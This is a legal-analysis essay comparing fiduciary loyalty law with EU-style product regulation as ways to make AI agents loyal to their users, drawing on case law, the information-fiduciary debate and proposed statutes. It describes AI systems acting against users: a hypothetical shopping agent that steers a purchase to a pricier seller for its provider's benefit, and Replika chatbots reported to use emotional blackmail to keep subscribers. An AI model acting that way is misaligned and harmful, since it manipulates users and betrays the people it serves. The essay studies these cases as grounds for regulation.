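# Can Duties of Loyalty Be Enforced Through Product Regulation Rather Than Relationship Law?

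## What is a duty of loyalty, and how does product regulation differ from it?

A duty of loyalty is a legal duty to act in another person's interests, without profiting from the position or letting one's own interests conflict with that person's. Lawyers owe it to their clients, trustees to the people whose property they manage, and directors to their companies. Anyone who owes this duty is a fiduciary. The duty comes from agency, trust and fiduciary law, here called relationship law because its rules govern relationships between particular people. Courts enforce the duty mainly through lawsuits by the wronged party.

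Product regulation sets conditions that a product such as a toy, a lift or a heart monitor must meet before anyone may sell it, and further conditions for keeping it on the market, whoever buys it. Lawyers rarely had reason to compare this body of law with the duty of loyalty until companies began to sell AI systems that shop, book and advise for people. These systems are mass-market products that do work people used to entrust to a broker or an assistant.

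### The hotel broker's secret fee

The UK Supreme Court's *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014) is a good example of disloyalty. A group of investors engaged Cedar, a hotel consultancy, to negotiate their purchase of the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel. In December 2004 they bought the company that held the hotel's lease for €211.5 million. Three months earlier, Cedar had signed an agreement with the seller for a €10 million fee if the sale went through, and the seller paid it in January 2005. The trial judge found that Cedar had never obtained the investors' fully informed consent. A buyer's negotiator has to be ready to advise against buying, but Cedar would not receive its fee if the investors walked away.

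Cedar broke two rules. The no-conflict rule bars fiduciaries from putting themselves in situations where their duty and their own interest may conflict, and the no-profit rule bars them from making money from their role. The UK Supreme Court treated the second as part of the first. American law has more specific rules. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that American courts treat as authoritative, calls the person who acts the "agent" and the person who benefits the "principal". It bars the agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business, from acting for the other side, from competing with the principal, and from using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone's purposes but the principal's.

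The principal's consent lifts these prohibitions only if it meets the Restatement's conditions. In obtaining consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Cedar could have kept its fee if it had fully disclosed the agreement to the investors and obtained their consent.

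Fiduciary law differs most from ordinary claims for damages in its remedy. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Tarnowski v. Resop* (1952), a man hired an agent to investigate a business of coin-operated music machines. The agent claimed to have thoroughly investigated 75 locations, but he had looked at only five and had taken a secret $2,000 commission from the sellers. The buyer cancelled the purchase, recovered $9,500 from the sellers, and then sued the agent. The court held that the buyer had an absolute right to the $2,000, regardless of what he had already recovered, and could also claim his losses and legal costs. He would have been entitled to the commission even if the deal had been profitable. It is enough that the agent was in a position where self-interest might tempt him, so courts do not inquire whether his advice was good.

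In *FHR* the justices went further and held that the €10 million belonged to the investors from the moment Cedar received it. If a fiduciary goes bankrupt, the client can therefore claim the money ahead of ordinary creditors and trace it into whatever the fiduciary bought with it.

The UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025) gives the fullest recent explanation of why the rule on fiduciaries' profits is so strict. Several businessmen had diverted an opportunity from the firms they served, and asked the court to let fiduciaries keep any profit that they could have made without a breach. All seven justices refused. Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, explained that the rule exists to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and that it deters them because they will inevitably have to surrender the profit. A court can soften the result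 by leaving the fiduciary an allowance for work and skill. The businessmen also argued that modern regulation had made the old rule irrelevant, but the court found that they had not substantiated this.

The duty is strict, but it does not bind everyone who gives advice. In the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), car dealers had arranged loans for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders, with partial disclosure or none. For one customer, Mr Johnson, the commission was a quarter of the amount he borrowed. The court held that the dealers were not fiduciaries. A person takes on the duty by assuming responsibility for someone else's affairs in circumstances that carry an expectation of loyalty, and a reasonable onlooker would understand that a dealer who offers to find finance is still trying to make money on the car. Mr Johnson still recovered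 the commission under a consumer-credit statute on unfair relationships. The court also observed that the financial regulator's rules for dealers and lenders are less rigorous than a fiduciary's duties.

### A teddy bear under EU product law

Suppose a company wants to sell a teddy bear with plastic eyes in the European Union. The Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which a newer regulation will replace in 2030, sets a general requirement that toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, must be too large for a child to swallow or inhale.

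The European standard for the mechanical safety of toys, EN 71-1, turns that sentence into a laboratory test. A technician twists the eye, then pulls it for ten seconds with a force of 90 newtons, roughly the weight of nine kilograms. The force is lower for very small eyes. If the eye comes off and fits inside a cylinder about three centimetres wide, the bear fails. Following the standard is voluntary. But once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard like this in the EU's Official Journal, it counts as a harmonised standard, and a toy that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the toy meets the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise.

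The bear then undergoes conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements. A manufacturer that has followed harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements may do this itself. It analyses the hazards, runs or commissions the tests, and compiles a technical file. If the standards leave a gap, or the manufacturer prefers another design solution, it must send a specimen to a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to examine products before sale. The manufacturer then signs a declaration that the bear complies, puts the letters CE on it, and keeps the file for ten years. The CE marking is the manufacturer's own statement, and quite possibly no public official has seen the bear.

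Officials get involved later, through market surveillance. National inspectors can buy toys anonymously, test them and demand the technical file. Manufacturers also have duties after sale, known as post-market monitoring. They must keep a register of complaints and, where the risk warrants it, test samples of toys they have already sold. If the bears' eyes come loose, the authority can order the company to correct the fault, withdraw the bears still in shops, or recall those already in homes. It can also alert authorities in the rest of the EU. In a recall, the company must normally offer buyers a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund.

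| | Relationship law: the hotel broker | Product regulation: the teddy bear |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The person or firm that undertook to act for a client | The manufacturer, with lesser duties on importers and shops |
| To whom | That client | The public, with authorities enforcing on its behalf |
| When someone checks | Usually after the client finds out and sues | Before sale, then by sampling |
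| Who checks | A court | The manufacturer or a notified body, then national inspectors |
| What counts as breach | A conflict or profit without informed consent, even if the client lost nothing | Failure to meet a legal requirement, even if nobody was hurt |
| Remedy | The fiduciary hands the profit to the client and pays for any loss | Correction, withdrawal or recall, and penalties under national law |

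Product regulation relies heavily on approval, testing and design rules that apply before harm occurs (*ex ante*), while relationship law relies heavily on lawsuits and damages afterwards (*ex post*). Cedar's clients, for example, began their claim almost five years after the seller paid the fee.

This distinction has exceptions, though. Recalls happen after products are sold, and a fiduciary's duty to disclose a conflict applies before the deal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes fiduciary obligations as prophylactic because they bring conflicts into the open before anyone exploits them. Neither system requires an injury. An inspector can act against a toy's loose eye before any child has choked, and the Minnesota court could take away a commission without asking whether the client was worse off.

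The deeper difference is in what is inspected. A laboratory measures a property of the bear. The decision in *FHR* depended on Cedar's position, specifically who was paying it and whether the clients knew, so the court did not need to measure how well Cedar negotiated. An inspector could test a product's behaviour exhaustively and still learn little about facts of that kind.

### Why AI systems raise the question

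Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give an example of disloyalty by an AI agent, a system that takes actions for its user. A user asks the agent to buy an item for less than $500. It finds the item at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because its provider, the company that develops it or offers it to users, has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's instructions, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai distinguish this problem from an AI agent misunderstanding its task or overspending. Here the agent works as its provider intended, and the provider has a conflict of interest because it gains when the user does less well.

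Amazon's shopping agent is a real example of this incentive. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an AI agent that buys products Amazon does not stock from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 it folded this into "Alexa for Shopping", which uses a shopper's purchase history, preferences and audio data to recommend products and buy them. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that Amazon has reason to keep shoppers in its app, to collect data on what they buy from competitors, and to favour its advertising partners. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives. This is evidence of a conflict of interest and thin disclosure, but the paper does not document a purchase that Amazon actually steered. A fiduciary would be in breach for the undisclosed conflict alone. Amazon may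 not be a fiduciary, however, because on the reasoning in *Hopcraft* a shop that offers to help its customers choose looks more like the car dealer than like Cedar.

Under the Restatement's commentary, software cannot itself owe the duty, because a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot be a principal or an agent. Kolt calls this the apparent consensus, but notes that the commentary describes only the position "at present" and that some scholars would extend agency law to programs with enough autonomy.

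Even if AI agents' legal status changed, practical problems would remain. Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or liberty to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. If a court ordered it to surrender profits, it would have none to give up. They add that several parties shape what the agent does: the company that trains the model, the one that runs it, the developer who builds a service on top, and the user.

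An earlier version of their paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, also argues that undivided loyalty to the user would produce a system willing to follow illegal or harmful orders. That conclusion seems hasty, because human fiduciaries owe undivided loyalty without having to break the law for anyone, and the American Law Institute limits the duty of obedience to lawful instructions. The point about many hands is harder to answer, because it leaves open which company should owe the duty when the software cannot.

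Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty of loyalty on developers, which train the models, and on deployers, which provide AI agents to users. They doubt that courts will impose the duty on their own, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent, and a shopper does not control Amazon. They conclude that the duty would have to come from a statute or a regulator.

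Relationship law seldom had to deal with small losses spread across many users. The investors in Monte Carlo had €10 million at stake, which was enough to justify a lawsuit. In Riedl and Desai's example, the user is $25 worse off. A million such purchases would cost users $25 million, but no single user would have a reason to hire a lawyer. Genasci Smith and colleagues raise the same problem with private lawsuits in general: the user cannot see the breach and usually loses little. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers can also use their terms of service to cap liability, require arbitration and exclude class actions. Some statutes forbid such waivers in particular professions. California, for instance, requires talent agencies to hold a licence and prohibits licensed agencies from splitting fees with the employers who hire their clients.

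That Californian rule already bars firms from doing business if they have a particular conflict of interest, but it doesn't apply to products. Product regulation is attractive here because one assessment covers every copy of the bear and no buyer has to sue. However, a provider can alter an AI system after sale, and the system, unlike a teddy bear, can treat each user differently.

The first question is whether rules can make loyal behaviour a condition of selling an AI system, as a firmly attached eye is a condition of selling a bear. The second is whether the provider would then owe the same duty that Cedar owed. The first depends on whether anyone can define loyalty in terms an assessor can check, which is complicated by disagreement over whether loyalty is a matter of motive or conduct. The second arises because a manufacturer has to satisfy only written requirements, while a fiduciary's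 duty covers all matters connected with the relationship. Kolt considers it one of the duty's main benefits that users need not foresee and prohibit every way an AI agent might act against them.

The second question depends partly on whether handing over the profit is part of being a fiduciary, as Lord Briggs held in *Rukhadze*, or a remedy for breach, as Lord Leggatt regarded it. If Lord Briggs is right, a regulator that fined a disloyal provider but left users with no claim to its profits would be enforcing only part of the duty. On Lord Leggatt's view, it might be enforcing the same duty with a different sanction.

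## What did the information-fiduciary debate settle?

Years before AI agents went on sale, American law professors were debating whether firms such as Facebook and Google should owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they hold. Both sides had to work out what loyalty could mean for a company with millions of users and no individual clients. Most of the same arguments now apply to AI providers.

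### Balkin's comparison with doctors and lawyers

The idea of an information fiduciary comes from Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) begins with doctors, lawyers and accountants, who learn people's secrets to do their work. They may use what they learn for the client, but not disclose it or use it against the client's interest. Balkin calls them information fiduciaries and argues that many online services now hold a similar position, because people cannot use them without trusting a company with sensitive information. If the company is legally a stranger to its users, it owes them only what its terms of service promise and may reserve the right to change those terms.

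Balkin's later restatement, *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), gives digital companies duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Confidentiality and care require them to keep users' data private and secure. Loyalty forbids them to manipulate users or betray their trust. It also requires them to design their systems to avoid conflicts of interest with users, for example by not encouraging addictive use. The duties "run with the data", so they also bind whoever receives it next.

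Balkin had a constitutional reason for comparing platforms with professionals. A company that sells facts about its users can argue that a law against such sales restricts speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) offers the fiduciary relationship as an answer. A stranger who learns a patient's diagnosis may have a right to publish it, but the patient's doctor generally doesn't, because the relationship limits what the doctor may do with the information. If platforms have that kind of relationship with their users, legislators can restrict them in a similar way.

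Balkin proposed duties that would vary with the service and the dependence it creates, whatever the company's size, so Facebook would not be held to the same standard as a paediatrician. He expected that statutes or regulations might spell out the duties, as they often do for the professions. Because the lines would be hard to draw, he also took up the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's suggestion that companies might volunteer for fiduciary status in return for tax incentives or legal immunities.

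### Khan and Pozen's objections

The best-known criticism came from Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they agreed with Balkin that the law should intervene but doubted that fiduciary duties were the right means. In *Balkanization on Balkinization*, Pozen called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair".

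Khan and Pozen first argue that a new duty to users would conflict with the duties company directors already have. The companies in question are incorporated in Delaware, where directors are fiduciaries for the company and its shareholders. They argue that a less addictive, less sensational and more private Facebook would be better for its users but less profitable, so directors would have to breach their duty to shareholders to fulfil the new one. Unless legislators changed corporate law, in their view, shareholders would still come first and users would get a diluted duty.

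In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), Tuch replies that this objection confuses directors with the company. Delaware law places its duty of loyalty on directors, while Balkin's proposal would place one on the company, so neither would owe both. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for customers while their directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Delaware law also requires directors to keep the company within the law. Directors who intentionally make the company violate its legal obligations can be personally liable, even if the violation raised profits.

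Tuch has the stronger legal argument. Balkin may even have conceded too much, since Khan and Pozen report that in conversation he had come to assume that directors' duties would need curtailing. But directors can obey a duty to users while reading it as narrowly as possible, and directors who answer to shareholders have good reason to do so. The duty's effect therefore depends heavily on how precisely legislators write it.

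The objection about business models is harder to answer. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, so Khan and Pozen see little economic reason for it to put users first, and they note that Balkin had ruled out dismantling its model of behavioural advertising. Tuch replies that temptation is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties, and that financial firms owe them despite strong incentives to favour themselves. His reply refutes the claim that a self-interested company cannot be a fiduciary, but it does not show that Facebook could obey the duty and still make money in the same way. Tuch accepts that a strict duty might cut off some of Facebook's income. He thinks such changes could be desirable, and that advocates need to be more specific about what the duties require. Legislators must therefore choose between a duty that is strong enough to protect users but will reduce companies'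 revenue and one that leaves revenue intact but will probably change little.

Khan and Pozen also doubted the comparison with doctors. A doctor needs sensitive information to apply expertise to an individual patient. Facebook gives people access to a communications network and chooses to require their data in exchange. This was a fair point about social media, but it has much less force against an AI agent that reads a user's messages, compares flights and books one. The AI agent exercises the kind of individual judgment people buy from a travel agent, and it needs to know something about the traveller to do so.

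Khan and Pozen's point about consent applies fully to AI agents. A client must know about a fiduciary's conflict of interest to approve it. Surveys they cited suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know the company collected data to classify their interests and traits.

#### Vagueness

A rule against betraying users' trust gives engineers little guidance. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) cites the privacy scholar Julie Cohen for the criticism that the information-fiduciary principle is too vague to implement. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who call their own version of the idea "data loyalty", give the fullest reply. *Legislating Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) proposes combining an open-ended duty with highly specific rules, and *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) turns that plan into a model statute.

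The first layer of the statute is a broad duty that bars a company from handling data or designing technology in a way that conflicts with the best interests of the people who entrust it with their data. A conflict exists when the company's share of the benefits is disproportionate to the risk those people bear. The second layer sets narrower rules for situations where betrayal is most likely, such as data collection and attempts to influence users. These rules limit targeted advertising, ban abusive design, and allow companies to collect only the data they need.

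Richards and colleagues limit the broad duty by tying it to each person's "exposure", meaning how vulnerable that person has become to the company through the data and choices it controls. Google would not have to remind Android users to brush their teeth, though a dental health app might have to. Neither could sell its users' data to insurers who might use it against them.

The specific rules answer the charge of vagueness fairly well. An inspector can compare the data an app collects with the data it needs. But the broad duty still depends on the word "disproportionate", and one of the essay's two versions of the test uses "significantly disproportionate". A judge could decide cases under either version, but a testing laboratory would need a threshold, or at least a procedure.

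The model duty is also less strict than the one Cedar owed the hotel investors, which Cedar breached simply by taking the undisclosed fee. Richards and colleagues describe the model duty as a duty not to betray, and it lets a company profit from its users unless the profit conflicts with their interests.

#### Enforcement and market power

Every version of the proposal needs someone to enforce it. Balkin left that role open to courts, legislatures and agencies. Richards and colleagues would let individuals sue, but they acknowledge that recent Supreme Court decisions on standing, the rules on who may bring a case, have made privacy lawsuits harder. In *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* (LPE Project, 2019), Harold Feld observed that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under judge-made law, and concluded that the idea was more valuable as a framework for legislation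 than as an enforceable relationship. The model statute's private right of action would help only users who can detect a breach and meet the standing rules, so enforcement would remain weak unless a public authority took it on.

Khan and Pozen's broadest concern was political. They attributed many of the harms to Facebook's business model combined with its market dominance, and feared that a fiduciary law would displace structural reforms. Khan had separately examined the case for splitting up the operations of companies like Facebook. Tuch answers that legislators should keep all options open, and that a strict duty might itself force changes that structural reformers want. Balkin's 2020 essay also discusses interoperability between services and the inspection of algorithms. None of this shows that legislators would still pursue structural reform after passing a loyalty law, and this can't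 be tested yet because Congress has not passed one. Khan and Pozen are right that a duty of loyalty does not give users of a dominant service an alternative to it.

They also thought the First Amendment advantage "probably chimerical" under the Supreme Court's recent free speech decisions. Courts have had little occasion to settle that point because they have had no loyalty statute to review.

### What legislatures did with the idea

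The US bill closest to Balkin's proposal is the Data Care Act, which senators introduced in 2018 and have reintroduced several times, most recently in 2025. The latest version, S. 3570, has 13 sponsors and went to the Senate Commerce Committee on December 18, 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative's tracking page. It was still there in September 2026, with no vote scheduled, according to the campaigning site Modern Action.

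The bill has a section called "Duty of Loyalty", but the duty is narrow. The 2021 text published by its lead sponsor, Senator Brian Schatz, bars an online service from using identifying data in a way that benefits the service to the user's detriment. The ban applies only if the use also causes foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or is unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. The 2025 bill keeps this test, according to a Congress Docket summary. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. In a state's lawsuit, the civil penalty can be the number of harmed users multiplied by the FTC Act's maximum daily penalty, which could make small losses across many people worth pursuing.

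The bill might not cover the AI agent in Riedl and Desai's example, which paid $450 for an item available at $425 because its provider had a deal with the seller. The bill applies only to the use of identifying data, and the agent could have steered the purchase without using any. Even if it had used some, a court would have to decide whether $25 is material harm or whether the steering was highly offensive. Although the bill is written as a duty owed to users, in substance it bans a class of harmful data uses. It has no general rule against conflicts of interest or undisclosed profits.

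The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill of 2022, cleared its House committee but never became law. Its first title was called "Duty of Loyalty", but Richards and colleagues point out that it contained specific protections, including a strong rule limiting data collection, rather than a general duty of loyalty. They consider such rules loyal in spirit, and they based their model statute on the bill, adding the missing general duty.

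State legislators have also tried to adopt the fiduciary model. Tuch counts the New York Privacy Act of 2019 among the bills that reflect it, and Richards and colleagues list a 2023 version among bills centered on data loyalty. By September 2024, 19 states had enacted privacy laws, but EPIC's *State Data Privacy Act* (2024), a model bill from a privacy advocacy group, describes most of them as heavily influenced by large technology companies and too weak to protect consumers properly. Congress may also override state laws. In April 2026, House Republicans released a bill that would replace them with a national privacy standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* (2026).

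India did put the word "fiduciary" into its data protection law. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 defines a "data fiduciary" as anyone who determines the purpose and means of processing personal data, the role European law calls a "controller". The Act requires data fiduciaries to secure data and report breaches, among other things, but it does not impose a general duty to put the individual's interests first.

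### What AI companies' terms accept

Hartzog (2023) argued in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the more exposed people are to large language models, the more loyalty lawmakers should demand from the companies deploying them. Providers do not offer it voluntarily. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for a Stanford project on loyal AI agents and found that none accepted fiduciary duties as of April 19, 2026.

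Greenwood sorts terms of service into four postures. The first is an express denial that the company is the customer's agent or fiduciary. OpenAI's business agreement does this by calling the parties independent contractors. The second, which Greenwood calls implicit risk allocation, appears in all four consumer products. The companies warn users about accuracy and professional advice, make them responsible for how they use the output, and limit their own liability. The third is silence or ambiguity, but Greenwood found no strong example among the four. The fourth is express acceptance of defined duties, such as loyalty and disclosure of conflicts, and none of the four products takes it. A premium subscription generally buys more access and capacity without changing the company's legal commitments. This weakens Boine's suggestion that subscriptions would make companies more loyal, at least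 as far as those commitments go.

Greenwood concludes that such terms rule out the most natural basis for fiduciary duties, an agency relationship. This is slightly stronger than the survey supports, because none of the four consumer agreements expressly denies agency, and Greenwood acknowledges that a court might find an agency relationship even where a company has disclaimed one. The terms do make agency harder to argue, because a company that tells users not to rely on its advice can say it never undertook to look after their affairs.

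Companies that sell software to law firms, by contrast, often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent within set limits, because lawyers could otherwise put attorney-client privilege at risk by using the software. This privilege keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended it to outsiders who act as the lawyer's agent and are needed for the legal advice. Greenwood takes the vendors' agreements to show that refusing duties is a commercial choice. He proposes that companies building AI agents accept a short list of duties by contract, and has published a sample contract with scenarios for testing a system against it. But law firms can insist on such terms because their professional obligations require it, and ordinary shoppers have no comparable leverage. The company may also reserve the right to rewrite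 its contractual duties, a weakness Balkin identified in 2014.

### Why courts are unlikely to act first

Courts could in principle impose the duty without a statute or a contract. Claire Boine, in a 2023 conference draft, argues that AI companies deserve fiduciary status but that judges alone are unlikely to grant it, except where a system directly replaces a human fiduciary such as a therapist. No judge had recognised a large online platform as a fiduciary when she wrote. The closest example was a 2020 complaint by the Massachusetts Securities Division against Robinhood, a share-trading app, on the ground that its algorithm did a broker's job. Boine takes this as proof that such duties are feasible, but the complaint shows only that a regulator was willing to argue for them.

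Even if judges recognised the duty, Boine expects that intention would be hard to establish. In many US states, a fiduciary breaches the duty of loyalty only by acting intentionally. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for instance, held in *Zastrow v. Journal Communications* (2006) that loyalty involves a state of mind and that carelessness is a different wrong. Boine thinks a judge assessing an AI system would look at the goal its designers gave it. But a general-purpose model has no single designed goal. A company can also train a system on a harmless-looking proxy for the company's real goal. And a system trained to maximise engagement may learn to promote inflammatory content even if nobody asked for it.

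Boine's example is Replika, a companion app whose maker once marketed it as a "therapist in your pocket". Its chatbots began romantic exchanges with users and used emotional blackmail to stop them deleting the app. A therapist should help patients become independent, but Replika's maker earned money when users kept subscribing. The chief executive said the company had never intended the chatbots' behaviour, and Boine is unsure whether a court would treat it as the company's intentional goal.

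This emphasis on intention seems at odds with the Minnesota court's decision about the coin-operated music machines, in which a secret commission was enough. The difference probably lies in the evidence. When a seller has paid the provider to steer purchases, the payment establishes the conflict, so nobody needs to study the system's goals. Intention matters more in cases like Replika's, where a system drifts towards behaviour that suits the company without a third party paying for it. Such drift may be the more common problem with trained systems, and relationship law is less well equipped to deal with it.

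Boine proposes that Congress name the AI companies that are fiduciaries and have an agency, perhaps the FTC, write measurable standards for loyalty. The agency would audit companies, both routinely and by surprise, and could fine them or restrict their operations. The proposal keeps the fiduciary label but borrows many of its methods from product regulation.

### Moving the duty from the company to the product

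Several of these difficulties disappear once loyalty becomes a condition of sale. Nobody argues that a toy company's directors betray their shareholders by fixing a bear's eyes on firmly to meet safety rules. The rule would apply to every provider that puts such a system on the market, so no one would have to decide whether a provider had undertaken a user's affairs, as the UK Supreme Court had to with the car dealers. Legislators could prevent companies from using their terms of service to escape the rule. An inspector could enforce it without a plaintiff who has standing, and if it prohibited a behaviour such as emotional blackmail to keep a subscriber, the company's intent would not matter.

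The conflict with business models would remain, because a regulator would have to decide whether a shopping agent's provider may take commissions from sellers at all, and any serious answer would cost some companies money. Market dominance would also remain, because a certificate for Amazon's shopping agent would not help users who want an alternative to Amazon.

In the United States, product regulation might make the free-speech problem worse. Balkin's defence depends on a relationship between the company and the person who trusted it, and a rule that applies to a product regardless of who buys it lacks that relationship. A provider could argue that the government was dictating what its system may recommend. Legislators could reduce this risk by writing the duty as one owed to users, as the Data Care Act does, but that would bring back part of the relationship law they were trying to avoid.

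A vague duty is harder to enforce through product regulation than in court. Judges can work out what a broad duty means case by case, after the event, but an assessor has to pass or fail a system before anyone has used it. The specific rules in Richards and colleagues' model statute could move into product regulation with little change, but the broad duty, which they included to catch disloyal behaviour that the specific rules miss, could not. Their statute also lets regulators write new rules as new threats emerge. A product regulator could have the same power, but could use it only after someone had noticed the new form of disloyalty.

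## Can loyalty be written as a list of requirements?

Scholars of fiduciary law disagree about whether loyalty depends on why people act or on what they do. This matters for product regulation because an assessor can observe a booking or a payment but cannot directly observe the reason for it.

### Motive or conduct

The legal scholar Lionel Smith thinks loyalty depends on motive. In *Can We Be Obliged to Be Selfless?*, he argues that loyalty is a requirement on how fiduciaries use their discretionary powers, not a duty in the strict sense, which another person would have a right to demand. If fiduciaries use a power disloyally, a court can undo the decision afterwards. Suppose a trustee sells a house to a friend at the market price. If loyalty depends on motive, the sale is loyal when the trustee thought it best for the beneficiaries and disloyal when the trustee was doing the friend a favour,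 even though the price and paperwork are identical.

On this view, testing an AI agent's behaviour cannot show that it is loyal, because two agents could book the same hotel for different reasons. A regulator could examine the goals the provider's staff set for the system, as Boine expects judges to do, but it would then be investigating a company's decisions rather than testing a product.

Stephen Smith, in *The Deed Not the Motive*, replies that the law should consider only whether fiduciaries carry out their task, such as executing a trust or providing legal services. He thinks it is not even possible to act loyally or disloyally in most fiduciary relationships. In *The Cough Drops on Loyalty*, Lionel Smith answers that this misses what is distinctive about acting for others, which lawyers cannot understand using only the concepts that apply when people act for themselves. Stephen Smith's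 position would make an assessor's work simplest, since the assessor would only need to check that the agent booked a suitable hotel. But he would have to explain why the Minnesota court awarded the buyer of the music machines his agent's secret commission without asking whether the buyer had lost money.

Matthew Conaglen's *Fiduciary Loyalty* (2010) argues that the duty of loyalty protects the performance of a fiduciary's other duties. A hotel broker, for example, has to negotiate competently, and the bans on conflicts and secret profits reduce the risk that temptation will make the broker negotiate badly. Because the bans are precautions, a court can enforce them without knowing what the broker was thinking. The court needs to know who paid whom, what the client knew and whether the client agreed, and documents can usually establish those facts. If Conaglen is right, regulators can write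 down much of the duty of loyalty in advance.

His account still has to distinguish forbidden conflicts from ordinary pay. Every provider that charges a subscription earns more when users stay, whether or not staying is good for them. Most commercial fiduciaries work for money, and in *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty*, Galoob and Leib argue that fiduciaries may have mixed motives as long as those motives are compatible with giving real weight to the other person's interests. This seems a sensible description of a good financial adviser, but "real weight" is no easier to measure than motive.

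The UK Supreme Court's *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026) shows how a court handles someone who is sincere but deceitful. Francesco Costa chaired a company whose shareholders had agreed to work towards selling it by the end of 2019, and the company put him in sole charge of the sale. He believed a later sale would bring a better price, so he let the other directors think the company was keeping to the agreement and did not tell them that his instructions to the company's advisers left out the deadline. The pandemic then destroyed the prospect of a profitable sale.

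Costa's lawyers argued that the duty of good faith governed only a director's thinking. All five justices held that it also covers conduct, so his honest belief did not excuse the deception. They also kept the long-standing rule that courts defer to a director's genuine view of what is best for the company.

The case concerned the statutory duty of company directors, so it does not settle the theory for every fiduciary, but it suggests how regulators could divide the issues. The court condemned the concealment without assessing the merits of Costa's business judgment. A product regulator could likewise write firm rules about payment and concealment while saying much less about which hotel is best. A certificate based on those rules would show that a system met them, but not that anyone's motives were good.

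### Rules and standards

Courts and legislatures have already turned parts of loyalty into rules of this kind. *Moving Along the Continuum of Loyalty* (Naftali Ben Zion, 2022) traces how they did it, using the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, states in advance which facts lead to which legal result, while a standard, such as "drive safely", leaves a judge to decide afterwards what it required. "Act in the client's interests" is worded as a standard, but over time courts derived from it the more specific prohibitions that Cedar broke.

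The trust-law scholar Robert Sitkoff, whose work Naftali Ben Zion discusses, calls loyalty a "primary" duty and the more specific prohibitions "subsidiary" duties. The subsidiary duties cover situations that recur in a particular field, while the primary duty still applies to everything else. Richards and colleagues gave their model privacy statute the same two layers.

The economic account of fiduciary law explains why the open-ended layer exists. In Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel's version, summarised in Benthall and Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fiduciary duties are contract terms. A client who hires an expert cannot foresee every situation, and it would be too expensive to negotiate over each one or watch the expert's every move. The duty of loyalty fills the gaps with the terms the parties would have agreed to if bargaining had cost nothing. The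 expert gives up the chance to profit at the client's expense and can charge more in return.

If, as this account holds, the duty exists to cover what nobody wrote down, a regulator that replaces it with a written list brings back the gaps. However, a regulator can write a much longer list than any client could. A traveller would never negotiate a ten-page agreement about hotel commissions for one booking, but a regulator can write those terms once and apply them to every traveller.

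Louis Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards depends on this kind of repetition. As Naftali Ben Zion explains, a rule costs more to create than a standard, but less for people to follow and for courts to apply. If a rule costs *R* more to write and saves *s* each time someone has to apply it, it becomes the cheaper choice once the number of applications, *n*, is large enough that *n* × *s* is greater than *R*. If a precise rule on hotel commissions cost $2 million more to write and saved ten cents per booking in advice, checks and disputes, it would pay for itself after 20 million bookings.

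A rule can punish harmless behaviour or miss harmful behaviour that its drafters did not foresee, and legislators have to revise it more often than a standard as circumstances change. Sitkoff describes the choice between rules and standards as weighing the cost of reaching decisions against the harm from wrong ones.

Commissions suit a rule because AI agents will face them constantly and in much the same form. A request to help choose between two cancer treatments is rarer and depends more on the person, so a rule is more likely to produce the wrong result. Naftali Ben Zion advises against replacing loyalty entirely with rules, and wants judges to give reasons that make the next case more predictable. A product regulator that turned each new form of disloyalty into a test would still need to rely on an open-ended duty in the first case of each.

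### Seven parts of loyalty

Loyalty has at least seven parts that a regulator might try to specify. The table gives a possible requirement for each part, worded for an AI agent that buys or books things, and the kind of check that requirement would need.

| Part of loyalty | Candidate requirement | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| No undisclosed payment | Before the user commits, the agent shows every payment to the provider that depends on the user's choice, with the amount | Yes or no |
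| No influence of payment on advice | When only the provider's payment changes, the agent's recommendation changes in no more than a set share of cases | Measurable threshold |
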